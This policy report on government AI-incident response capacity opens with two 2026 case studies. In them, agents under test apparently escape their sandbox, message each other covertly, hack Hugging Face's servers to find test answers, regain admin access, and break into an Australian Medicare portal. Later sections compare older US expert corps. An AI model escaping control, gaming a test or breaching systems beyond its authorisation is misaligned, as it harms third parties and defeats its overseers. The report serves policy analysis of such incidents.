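# Building government capacity to respond quickly to AI incidents

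## What a government needs in place before an AI incident

Governments keep specialists ready for emergencies that ordinary officials cannot handle, such as disease outbreaks or lost radioactive material, but few have anything comparable for artificial intelligence. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or misuse of an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. A government's response capacity consists of the people, legal powers, money, equipment and practised procedures it uses to respond to an incident. Its oversight capacity is its ability, between incidents, to test AI systems, receive incident reports and enforce duties on developers.

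Two events in 2026 left an unusually detailed record of what a response involves. Both began with agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

### July 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Starting on 8 July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's production servers to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and reported that the company had hired outside forensic specialists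 and gone to the police. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on its research systems led OpenAI to start an internal investigation. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, shared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore known about the attack for at least four days before anyone could tell it where the attack came from.

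Stopping the agents took even longer. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company shut down all work with the main model's family on 23 July and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July its staff found one more version from the same family and shut that down too.

The same report showed how much the company had seen beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to the hacking test. They advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service and took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The main finding in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)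 was that OpenAI had missed these signs or failed to act on them.

### June to September 2026: the Medicare portal

The Australian case did far less damage and took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia, and read public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this happened on 18 June, but government documents released in November date it to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time (timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

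OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, after reviewing old agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in by the Prime Minister's date, or 83 days by the date in the documents. OpenAI attributed the delay after 12 August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

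The email went to a public inbox for security tip-offs, labelled "security vulnerability". Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They began checking the claim on 14 September, after a weekend, and confirmed it on 15 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency also reported the matter that day to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

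Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, along with a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and nobody had found evidence that it reached patient records.

### The tasks of a response

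Between them the two cases show seven tasks, and the skills they call for differ a good deal.

| Task | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The right officials learn of the event quickly | Ordinary duty staff can receive a report; a legal duty is needed to make a reluctant developer send one |
| Triage | Someone judges how serious it is and who should handle it | Cyber duty staff, with an AI specialist on call |
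| Diagnosis | Investigators work out what the system did, why, and whether it is still doing it elsewhere | AI specialists with access to the developer's records |
| Containment | The activity stops and does not restart | Cyber staff at the victim's end; the developer, or a legal power over it, at the other |
| Evidence | Logs, model versions and test environments survive | Forensic staff for the victim's servers; AI specialists and legal power for the developer's |
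| Help to victims | Systems come back and people at risk get a warning | Ordinary cyber and emergency staff |
| Public account | Citizens get a version the developer did not write alone | Officials, with AI specialists to check the facts |

Most of the delay in the Medicare case was on the company's side. The Australian government's handling took up nine of the roughly 92 days between the break-in and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. A better inbox would have saved a few days, and a legal duty to report might have saved weeks. Such duties are starting to appear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, under which developers should report loss of control of an AI system as a "critical safety incident". Such a duty would not have caught everything in 2026, though, because developers can report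 only the incidents they notice, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only when it went back through old records.

A small amount of AI expertise might do the most good in triage. Services Australia's staff handled the email as they would any tip about a software flaw, by checking whether the flaw was real and then working to fix it. This was competent work that ordinary cyber staff could do, but an AI specialist would probably have asked further questions on the first day, such as what else the agent had touched and how many other agents were running with the same instructions. OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the test run on is a similar case, but it is weaker evidence for specialists because the relevant knowledge was already in the company and did not reach the people who needed it. People at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May, but by the company's own account, the leaders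 of the July response did not realise the messages were significant.

Diagnosis depends on specialists more than any other task. Hugging Face's staff used AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A government team would want to vet and install such a model before it is needed. The US AI Action Plan similarly calls for AI to be part of the "fly-away kits" that incident response teams carry.

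Even so, Hugging Face could reconstruct only what had happened on its own servers. Forensic work there could not have shown why it happened, because that evidence was in OpenAI's records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that set. Agents stuck on seemingly impossible tasks had looked for another way to pass.

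Access to the developer therefore depends on law as much as skill. OpenAI gave access to two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's own 37-page report. But OpenAI had requested the analysis and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but leaves out the May sightings, the alarm of 27 June and the slow shutdown after 19 July. A government deciding whether the company had been careless would most want to examine those events, and an investigator with statutory powers could set its own dates to include them.

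*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts a runaway system, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. Gruetzemacher argues that without neutralisation, conditions return to what they were. His framework is a proposal aimed at catastrophes, but it fits the events of July fairly well. OpenAI cleaned up on 5 and 6 July, restarted on 7 July and lost control again on 8 July. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get administrator rights again. Someone has to decide when a restart is safe, and in July that was OpenAI, whose own research was waiting on the decision.

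At the extreme end of Gruetzemacher's scale, containment means cutting off networks, computing centres or even electricity. AI specialists could advise on that, but the work would fall to infrastructure operators and whoever holds emergency powers. Nothing in 2026 tested this kind of containment. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, "bounded", which is very costly but possible to contain, and "strict", which is permanent. Both of the 2026 cases look like deviations, so they are more useful for planning the paperwork and first phone calls than for planning the response to a national emergency.

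The remaining work is more familiar. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced passwords and access keys, as companies do after a break-in. In Australia, politics and timing shaped the public account. Staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the emails became public only because a senator asked for them.

### How a control incident differs from a cyberattack

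*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI incidents into two groups. In the first, AI is the object of the incident, such as when someone steals a model or corrupts its training data. In the second, AI is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction causes the harm. This group includes both a criminal using a chatbot to help build a weapon and an agent malfunctioning with no criminal involved.

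A control incident, the last of these kinds, is an AI incident in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaches limits its operator had set. This definition closely follows one that three US agencies published in October 2026 in a set of voluntary practices. According to the National Law Review, a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. An event can be both, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare were, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent moving physical machinery or making payments without authorisation.

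The word "uninstructed" distinguishes control incidents from attacks. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and the event as an attack by that outsider. If the agent departs from its task without any such instruction, the event is a control incident.

Unlike a hacker, who hides and will not help responders, the operator of a stray agent is usually an identifiable company that can switch the agent off and has records of what it did. The company also has a legal and commercial interest in how the incident is explained. The problem may lie in the model itself, in which case every other copy could have it too.

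Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with a cyberattack or a control incident. On 16 July Hugging Face could not say whether criminals had misused a commercial model or were running a free one, and its disclosure did not mention that the agents might have no human attacker behind them. A government with a separate team for each type of incident would have sent the wrong team.

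### Four ways to hold expertise

Specialists of this kind are scarce, and many of them work for the companies a government might have to investigate. To call on them, a government needs a cadre, an identified group of trained experts it can send to an emergency. It can maintain a cadre in four basic ways, which differ most in what they cost during the long periods between emergencies.

A standing team consists of full-time staff whose job is to prepare for emergencies and respond to them. This arrangement is the fastest to respond and the most expensive to maintain. For example, if a government employed 40 specialists at $300,000 each a year, including overheads, the team would cost $12 million a year even if no incident occurred. The staff can test models and run exercises between incidents, but this daily work could displace emergency response as the team's main job.

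A standby roster lists government employees with other jobs who have agreed to deploy when called. Other budgets already cover their salaries, so the extra cost is training. Training 40 people for ten days a year takes 400 working days, or a little over half a million dollars on the same assumptions. The roster works only if the employees' managers let them go, and those managers will want to keep them during a large emergency. A roster also cannot supply skills the government does not already employ, which is a serious limit for AI.

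A reserve avoids that problem. Its members work outside government, which vets and trains them in advance and calls them up for short service. Training costs about as much as it does for the roster, but a reserve also needs security clearances, an administrative office and some form of job protection. It gives the government access to people who would never take a full-time government salary. In the Hugging Face case, though, some of the most useful reservists might well have been OpenAI employees, and a government could hardly have sent them to investigate their own employer.

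Contracted capacity means response services that a government buys in advance from private firms. The idle cost is the retainer, which pays a firm to keep people available. This form is probably the quickest to set up because the firm has already hired the staff. But these firms also work for developers. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike during its July response, so a government with CrowdStrike on retainer would have had to resolve a conflict of interest before work could start.

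### Build time and activation time

Officials who call a response team fast usually mean that it has a short activation time, which runs from the call for help to the start of useful work. This differs from build time, which runs from the formal decision to create the team to its first real deployment. The time the team takes to reach planned strength is a separate figure and is often longer.

A short activation time helps only once the team exists. If a government decides on 1 January 2027 to create a team that can deploy in two days but takes four years to build, the team will be ready on 1 January 2031, 30 months too late for an incident on 1 July 2028. A rougher arrangement might take one year to build and ten days to activate. With one incident every summer for ten years, starting in 2027, the first team would miss four and reach six within two days, while the rougher arrangement would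 miss one and reach nine within ten days.

Whether a two-day or a ten-day response team is better depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a team that took ten days to start would have missed the attack, though it would have been in time for much of the diagnosis and for any argument about restarting. Both response times count from when somebody calls the team. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew there was a reason to call for 83 days, and after a delay that long the difference between two days and ten hardly matters.

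## The US Civilian Response Corps, 2004 to 2012

The Civilian Response Corps was a US attempt to keep civilian experts ready to deploy to wars and collapsing states abroad. Its planners called for a standing team able to leave within 48 hours, backed by a standby roster and a reserve. The State Department, which ran the corps, waited four years for the first dedicated funding, never brought the corps to its planned size, and disbanded it in 2012.

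### Why the State Department wanted a corps

In the 1990s, American soldiers in Haiti, Somalia and Bosnia ended up creating court systems, helping police forces and building local government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many officials came to see weak states as a direct threat to the United States, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought far more of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service's December 2012 history, *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*, six studies between 2003 and 2005 recommended units of civilian experts who could deploy quickly. In July 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell set up the Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization.

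Powell acted before Congress had passed a law establishing the office. Senators Richard Lugar and Joe Biden had introduced a bill that February to give the office legal standing, a response force and an emergency fund that Congress would refill each year. The full Senate never took it up, and a version became law only in October 2008. In the meantime the office had to borrow what it needed, and at the start of 2005 its 37 staff came from several departments.

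In 2006 it formed a small pilot group of serving and retired government employees, and in the second half of that year it sent members to Darfur, Lebanon, Chad and Nepal. It therefore took about two years to make a first deployment, though this involved only a handful of people and may be too small to count as one.

The full plan followed in February 2008 and had room for 4,250 people. The table sets it beside what existed four years later.

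| Component | Members | Notice to deploy | Planned strength | Strength, January 2012 | Abroad on 6 January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Government employees with no other job | 48 hours | 250 | 131 | 36 |
| Standby | Government employees with other jobs | 30 days | 2,000 | 590 | 6 |
| Reserve | Experts from outside the federal government | 45 to 60 days | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The terms of service differed for active, standby and reserve members. On a recruiting page from September 2012, the State Department promised active members at least eight weeks of training a year and said they could expect to spend up to 60% of their time on deployments of three to six months. Standby members might get two weeks of training and could go abroad for up to 90 days if their supervisors agreed. Reservists would have signed up for four years, with up to one year of compulsory deployment and a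 right to return to their old jobs. President George W. Bush had told Congress in 2007 that the civilian reserve would work much like the military reserve.

### What Congress paid for

The first dedicated money came in June 2008, nearly four years after the office opened. The sums below cover both the office and the corps. US fiscal years run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted |
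|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | $248.6 million | $65 million in June 2008, $75 million in March 2009 |
| 2010 | $323.3 million | $150 million, followed by $70 million in rescissions |
| 2011 | $184 million | Stopgap funding at the 2010 rate until March 2011, when a House bill would have cut it to $47 million |
| 2012 | $92.2 million | $8.5 million, plus $21.8 million from the department's general budget |

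According to the Congressional Research Service, the $140 million from 2008 and 2009 was enough to set up all 250 active posts and 500 standby posts. The rescissions, in which Congress cancelled money it had already granted, did more damage than their size suggests because the department took the savings from deployments and equipment. Congress had set aside $26.7 million for deployments in 2010 and $25 million for equipment. After the rescissions, the department spent $12.3 million on deployments and $1.1 million on equipment. Spending on policy and planning at headquarters rose from $21.1 million to $27.2 million.

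The reserve, the part of the plan closest to today's proposal for an AI reserve corps, never received funding. The administration requested money for it only once, $63.6 million in the 2010 budget. Appropriators in both chambers refused because they wanted the two government components built first. A year later the Senate committee called the corps's timelines for hiring, training and deployment "overly ambitious and unrealistic", and said it would consider a reserve only once the programme had a record of effective operations.

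Cost probably mattered too. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the reserve would cost $87 million in its first year and $47 million in its second. This was $43,500 and then $23,500 per reservist for recruiting, screening, training and equipment, before any deployment. In December 2010 the administration dropped the reserve and proposed a cheaper list of outside experts, who could refuse a call and would have no right to return to their old jobs afterwards.

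### How many joined and how many went

In early 2010 the administration expected to have 247 active members trained and ready by the end of September. In mid-2010 the office stopped building the active component to rethink which specialties it needed and which agencies should supply them. It was still deciding at the start of 2012, when it had 131 active members.

The standby roster grew faster, but then fell from 1,062 members in January 2011 to 590 a year later. The State Department accounted for the entire drop, as its contribution fell from 724 to 222. The other agencies together supplied slightly more people than before.

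On 6 January 2012, the office and the corps had 51 people deployed in ten countries, nine of them office staff and 42 corps members. Thirty were in Afghanistan, 11 were in Sudan, and no other country had more than two. About 27% of active members and 1% of standby members were abroad, although active members had signed up to spend 60% of their time deployed. That day may not have been typical, since 68 people had been deployed three weeks earlier. Still, the 2010 budget request had allowed for up to 1,000 members to go abroad in one year.

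Some missions were larger. After an uprising in Kyrgyzstan in April 2010, the office helped write a six-month plan and sent 18 of its staff and 17 corps members to carry it out. It also sent several dozen advisers to South Sudan before that country's independence. These missions were useful, but they were planned assignments in support of an embassy, so they provide little evidence of whether the corps could have sent people within 48 hours.

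### The Afghanistan surge went around the corps

Afghanistan should have suited the corps better than any other emergency, but most of the civilians the government sent there were not corps members. The number of civilians working under the US ambassador in Kabul rose from 320 in January 2009 to 768 a year later and 1,142 by January 2012, according to *Lessons from the U.S. Civilian Surge in Afghanistan, 2009-2014* (Erickson, Hassan and colleagues, 2016), a Princeton University study based on more than 50 interviews. (The Defense Department counted its own civilians separately, and their number rose from 394 to 2,929.) The corps had 24 members in the country in January 2012, about 2% of the ambassador's civilians.

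Neither the State Department nor the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had people to spare. The army keeps 110 to 115 soldiers for every 100 posts so that some can train or travel. The two agencies had 80 or 90 people for every 100 posts. The State Department chose not to order diplomats to Afghanistan. Instead, it and USAID offered volunteers an extra 70% of base salary and up to 50 days of leave a year, but still had too few volunteers.

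They made up the difference with temporary staff. The State Department used a hiring authority known as "3161", after the section of the US Code that allows temporary appointments of up to five years. USAID used a similar authority but had no team that could recruit on this scale, so it brought back seven retired officers, who advertised on the government's jobs website and on Monster.com and interviewed most candidates by telephone.

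The ambassador gained 448 civilians in the first year, more than three times the active strength the corps reached after seven years. Individual recruits still waited months for security and medical clearances, even though the State Department had set up a full-time team to process clearances and let people deploy after a quick ethics check, before the full one was done. Deputy Secretary of State Jacob Lew held weekly calls to track every recruit from every agency. By December 2011 the agencies had filled 90.6% of 1,261 posts, although the Justice and Agriculture departments were each at least a quarter below their targets.

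The pace left time for only four to six weeks of training for temporary staff, with no language lessons. Those bound for the provinces spent one or two of those weeks on exercises with the military at a base in Indiana. Recruits varied enormously in quality. One, Carter Malkasian, had an Oxford doctorate and fluent Pashto, and settled conflicts in a district where he advised the Marines, while another arrived in Kabul with a walking frame. When their terms ended, most temporary staff could get permanent jobs only by applying as outside candidates, so the government lost much of the experience it had paid for.

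Erickson and colleagues advise against repeating the exercise, because short-term staff are poorly suited to work like building a functioning ministry. They are more positive about the "bullpen" at USAID's Office of Transition Initiatives, which supports countries going through political change. The office keeps a list of about 45 experienced contractors, guarantees them no days of work, and pays them only when it uses them. A former USAID official doubted that the bullpen could grow to the roughly 387 people the surge needed. That objection seems weaker for AI incidents, because a government would probably want dozens of specialists rather than hundreds.

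### Why the corps failed

Embassies and the State Department's regional bureaus rarely asked for the corps, and nobody senior enough made them use it. I think the record supports that explanation better than the usual one, a lack of money.

A lack of money explains the four lost years before 2008, the missing reserve and the rapid decline after 2010. It does not explain why the office had only 131 active members nearly three years after March 2009, by which time Congress had funded 250, or why those members were short of work. In 2010 Laura Hall reported in *Once More, with Feeling* that the corps had more than 100 trained full-time responders and was not fully using them. The smaller deployment budget may have kept some at home, but Hall's explanation was that embassies and regional bureaus found their own extra staff in a crisis.

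Ryan McCannell reached much the same view in *The Fate of the Civilian Surge in a Changing Environment*, written about 2016. A former active member told him that staff spent most of their time "in limbo", waiting in Washington for assignments that seldom came. One agency eventually stretched the meaning of "crisis response" to use its corps members to cover ordinary staff shortages in peaceful countries. Hall helped found the office, while McCannell worked for USAID, its main rival, so their agreement on this point is some evidence that they were right.

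Embassies had several reasons to avoid the office. Ambassadors already led the response to a crisis in their country and saw little wrong with that arrangement. The office had designed its planning methods for long, expensive interventions, while most embassies were dealing with smaller problems. Its slow start also made embassies doubt that its teams would help. Late funding kept the office weak, so embassies avoided it, and the Senate committee then wanted to see results before providing more money.

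A determined Secretary of State could have broken that circle, but two decisions suggest that the corps never had such backing. The first was to keep the new office out of Iraq for fear that the work there would overwhelm it. This was sensible management, but Iraq was a large part of the reason the office existed. The second was the department's decision not to mobilise the office's crisis teams after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, although the office and the Pentagon had recently rehearsed a similar disaster. USAID led the relief effort instead. The Afghanistan surge shows what the same department could do when the White House insisted and a deputy secretary checked the numbers every week, although the surge also had far more money.

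Rivalry with USAID probably limited the corps's role more than its size. USAID had run a disaster assistance office since 1964 and the Office of Transition Initiatives since 1994, both with their own ways of finding extra staff, and its leaders wanted to expand these rather than the corps. USAID supplied 35 of its planned 91 active members, a worse shortfall than at the State Department (47 of 68) or the Justice Department (30 of 62). Some of that gap may reflect the halt of 2010. The bigger problem was perhaps that anyone who needed help quickly could call USAID instead of the corps.

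Many critics blame the State Department's culture. McCannell, borrowing from researchers at the think tank RAND, compares civilian agencies to a police department, where everyone is always busy, and the military to a fire department, where people wait for the alarm. The police comparison fits the standby roster, whose members needed their supervisors' consent to go, better than the active component, whose members had no other job and were free to go.

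The lack of a domestic constituency mainly affected the corps's budget. In *The (Many) Hurdles to U.S. Stabilization Operations*, an essay from about 2014, former Pentagon analyst Renanah Miles points out that few voters or politicians want to pay for rebuilding other countries. The corps's most powerful supporters were in the Defense Department, which hoped to hand over some of the work, and on the congressional committees that write laws. The committees that grant money were much less supportive, and Miles argues that the State Department made little effort to persuade them. That would help explain why the reserve went unfunded, but voters' indifference cannot have stopped an ambassador from requesting a team that already existed.

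### From the corps to the end of its successor

In November 2011 the Obama administration folded the office into a new Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations. The bureau began cutting the active component towards 50 members, a fifth of the number planned. In 2012 it disbanded the corps and focused on smaller projects run within the State Department. One official described relations with the other agencies as "bridges burned, or at least heavily damaged". In 2013 USAID turned the office that had managed its share of the corps into an internal "firehouse" of a few dozen contractors, modelled on the bullpen. The State Department bureau later started something similar.

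In September 2012 attackers struck the US consulate in Benghazi, Libya. John Mongan recalls in *The End of CSO* that the attack ended policymakers' willingness to send specially trained and equipped diplomats into dangerous places. He considers those deployments the best work the office and bureau had done, but he worked there from 2005 and is not a neutral source. The attack came too late to explain the corps's failure, though it made a revival less likely. From 2020 the bureau spent much of its effort planning for ten fragile countries under a law from President Trump's first term.

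The second Trump administration sent Congress a plan to reorganise the State Department on 29 May 2025. The department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) argued that regional bureaus should take back work from specialised ones, many of which would then be redundant. The regional bureaus had resisted the reconstruction office from the beginning, and the plan settled the dispute in their favour. It abolished the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, according to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2025). On 11 July the department made its final staff cuts, which Meyer (2025) puts at more than 1,300 people across all its offices.

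The 2008 law was supposed to stop anyone from dismantling the reconstruction office without Congress's consent. Mongan reported that, by late 2025, the coordinator's post set out in law appeared to have moved to the department's refugee bureau, and the bureau that had done the work no longer existed.

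## Two expert teams that lasted: disease investigators and nuclear emergency scientists

The State Department disbanded its corps eight years after Colin Powell set up the office that ran it. Two other American teams of civilian experts have lasted far longer. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), which investigates disease outbreaks, began in 1951. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), which handles nuclear threats and radiation accidents, began in 1974 or 1975. The EIS trains newcomers in full-time, two-year posts, while NEST calls on scientists who spend most of their time on other work.

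### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The EIS is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which the government founded in 1946 to help states control infectious disease. The CDC's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, needed people who could go to an outbreak and work out its cause, but there were hardly any to hire, and his first search found only two interested physicians, neither trained in epidemiology. He decided to train investigators himself, but failed to get the money until he argued that the country needed them to detect a secret biological attack, presumably by the Soviet bloc.

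The Korean War had begun in June 1950, and Congress accepted the argument. The first class started in July 1951 with 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer (CDC, *Timeline*). That October, Langmuir and Andrews presented the service to the American Public Health Association in a paper named for the service's official purpose, *Biological Warfare Defense* (1952). Langmuir later wrote that his real aim had been to spread the understanding of epidemiology in war and peace.

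Conscription helped fill the class. From 1950 the government could draft young doctors, and two years in the Public Health Service, which included the CDC, counted as military service, so doctors could investigate outbreaks instead of joining the army. The draft is a weaker explanation for why the service lasted, because it ended in 1973 and the EIS still had no shortage of candidates decades later. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*, a review of its work from 2005 to 2014, puts the intake at about 80 officers a year from more than 500 applicants.

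According to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, officers begin with a course of about four weeks on tracking disease, investigating outbreaks, informing the public and responding to emergencies. They then take up posts at CDC headquarters, in state or local health departments, or in other organisations. Classroom teaching makes up about 5% of the two-year programme, and officers learn the rest on the job. Each must take part in a field investigation and write up results for publication. With 80 new officers a year, about 160 would be serving at any time.

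In 1955, EIS officers traced 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California. By the mid-2000s, about 2,700 officers had carried out an estimated 10,000 investigations, according to *Epidemiology and Public Health at CDC*. That averages three or four a week for more than half a century.

Posting officers in health departments also shortens the response, because an officer who already works for a state can start on a local outbreak the day someone reports it. For outbreaks elsewhere, the CDC has to send someone, usually after local authorities ask for help, and a typical travel time is hard to establish.

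The CDC itself has lost about 27% of its staff since fiscal year 2024, according to Federal News Network's *CDC’s Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026). The health department laid off large numbers of CDC employees in 2025, reversed many of the layoffs, and then made a second round of cuts to reach people it had missed. On 28 May 2026, with one of the worst Ebola outbreaks on record spreading overseas, the acting director of the CDC's centre for emerging infections, Chris Braden, urged his staff to volunteer and called airport screening an immediate need. In a survey of 340 employees at the centre, half described their morale as low.

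These figures cover the whole agency or one of its centres, so the current size of the EIS is uncertain. The estimate of 160 officers holds only if classes have not shrunk. Even if every training post survived, the cuts could still damage the programme, because officers learn mostly from experienced colleagues.

### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the sender was paid. The threat was a hoax, but it prompted the government to create a secret team to search for nuclear weapons and radioactive material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A History of NEST*. The "S" in the team's name, NEST, originally stood for "Search". The team belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and the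 laboratories that design them.

Few people work for NEST full time. Most members are scientists, federal law enforcement officers and regulators who take time out of their ordinary jobs to prepare. WGCU News (2024) likened them to a volunteer fire department with high-level security clearances. The Department of Energy gives the example of a physical scientist at its Los Alamos office who is also on call for radiation accidents. The main sources of experts include the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, according to an older NNSA fact sheet. Some volunteers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025), another Energy Department site, are on call to go anywhere in the world after a contamination incident.

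NEST is therefore close to a standby roster, although contractors run the laboratories and formally employ many of the scientists. The usual weakness of a roster is that managers refuse to release staff. This matters less for NEST because the laboratories' managers answer to the same department that deploys it, and the scientists use much the same knowledge in both roles. A supervisor in another US agency had far less reason to lend the State Department someone for an embassy in South Sudan.

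NNSA's brochure *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* gives one telephone number for requests for help, at an emergency operations centre that, unlike the inbox at Services Australia, is open day and night. The team gives technical help to the federal agency leading the response, or to the Defense Department, but does not take charge itself. It works under a mixture of laws, presidential policies and international agreements. The Energy Department's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026) renewed the department's internal rules for the team on 5 August 2026. The rules cover accidents with American nuclear weapons, among other duties set by law.

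NEST's Radiological Assistance Program responds to radiation accidents with teams based in regions across the country. Their standard is to be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours and within four hours at other times, according to a Nuclear Emergency Support Team (2026) briefing. The teams have detectors that can be carried by hand, in a backpack or in a vehicle, instruments that identify the radioactive substance, and tools for sampling air and soil. NEST also has aircraft that measure radiation on the ground and in the air, with scientists and pilots on call all year, according to the Energy Department's NEST web page.

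NEST's exercises have been less reassuring than its equipment lists. In December 1986, when it was more than ten years old, NEST took part in Mighty Derringer, an exercise that imagined terrorists with a nuclear device in Indianapolis. The scenario ended with a large part of the city in ruins. Officials judged the exercise a success overall, but according to National Security Archive's *Mighty Derringer* (2012), it also revealed problems with finding the bomb, containing the contamination and coordinating the agencies. A later exercise, Mirage Gold in 1994, was controversial, and National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* includes documents on its aftermath. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, so the evidence about how well NEST can do its original task comes largely from exercises like these.

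### The search for Cosmos 954

The team's work in Canada in 1978 is better evidence, because the emergency was real. Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite that tracked ships by radar and was powered by a small nuclear reactor containing about 45 kg of enriched uranium. It was supposed to lift the reactor into a higher orbit at the end of its life, but it failed and began to fall. The dates below come mainly from *Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018), an introduction to the Canadian military's own report on the operation.

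| Date | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1977 | Officials learn that the satellite is in trouble | |
| 6 December | The Energy Department begins planning | |
| 19 December | The National Security Council forms a group to plan a search | |
| 18–19 January 1978 | Washington tells its allies | The government learns that the satellite could land in Canada |
| 20 January | An Energy Department task force starts work | The defence department alerts its commanders and its Nuclear Accident Support Team |
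| 22 January | Field teams are on two hours' notice, with NEST's equipment aboard four transport aircraft | |
| 23 January | | The air base at Edmonton learns that the satellite will cross its region the next day |
| 24 January | NEST leaves for Canada | A 22-person military team flies to Yellowknife, and the first civilian scientists reach Edmonton |

On 12 January the Americans also asked the Soviet government, which owned the satellite, for information. The Soviets confirmed that they had lost control of it. They called the power plant "explosive-proof" and said that any contamination would need only "limited usual measures of cleaning up". One US official wondered what the usual measures were for a reactor falling from space. The planners did learn from the replies that the reactor was supposed to burn up on the way down, which gave them some comfort.

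The satellite broke up over northern Canada at 6.58 a.m. Eastern time on 24 January. President Jimmy Carter called Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to offer help, and Trudeau accepted at once. NEST specialists reached Edmonton the same day. *The Search for COSMOS-954*, a chapter in a book on search theory, reports that about 120 of them arrived that evening. Dean and Lackenbauer write that the first Americans arrived around mid-morning and that the number peaked at 120 two weeks later, so the size of the first group is uncertain.

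NEST brought two gamma-ray spectrometers, which detect and identify radiation, and Canadian crews helped fit them into Hercules transport planes. The planes flew back and forth, 1,000 feet up, over a strip about 600 km long and 50 km wide. The search had begun by 2.30 a.m. on 26 January, within two days of the crash, when one plane passed over a cabin where a group of travellers was spending the winter. By 28 January the planes had covered the whole strip at least once.

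Each hour in the air produced data that took four hours of computer time to process, so a 12-hour flight could occupy a computer for two days. Helicopters went to the promising spots, and three-person teams landed to collect the debris. But on 28 January two of the travellers, returning to their camp by dog sled, found twisted metal sticking out of the river ice in an area where the planes had detected nothing. A week later a recovery team found beryllium rods emitting more than 100 roentgens an hour, enough to kill someone who held them for a few hours.

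About 10,000 people lived in the area at risk, and officials struggled to explain the danger to them. In the village of Snowdrift, people scattered when a military team arrived, and a general had to fly in the next day to explain. Official advice was inconsistent. In March the government dismissed the particles near Great Slave Lake as a nuisance, while a scientist at the nuclear regulator was warning one town not to make tea from the top layer of snow.

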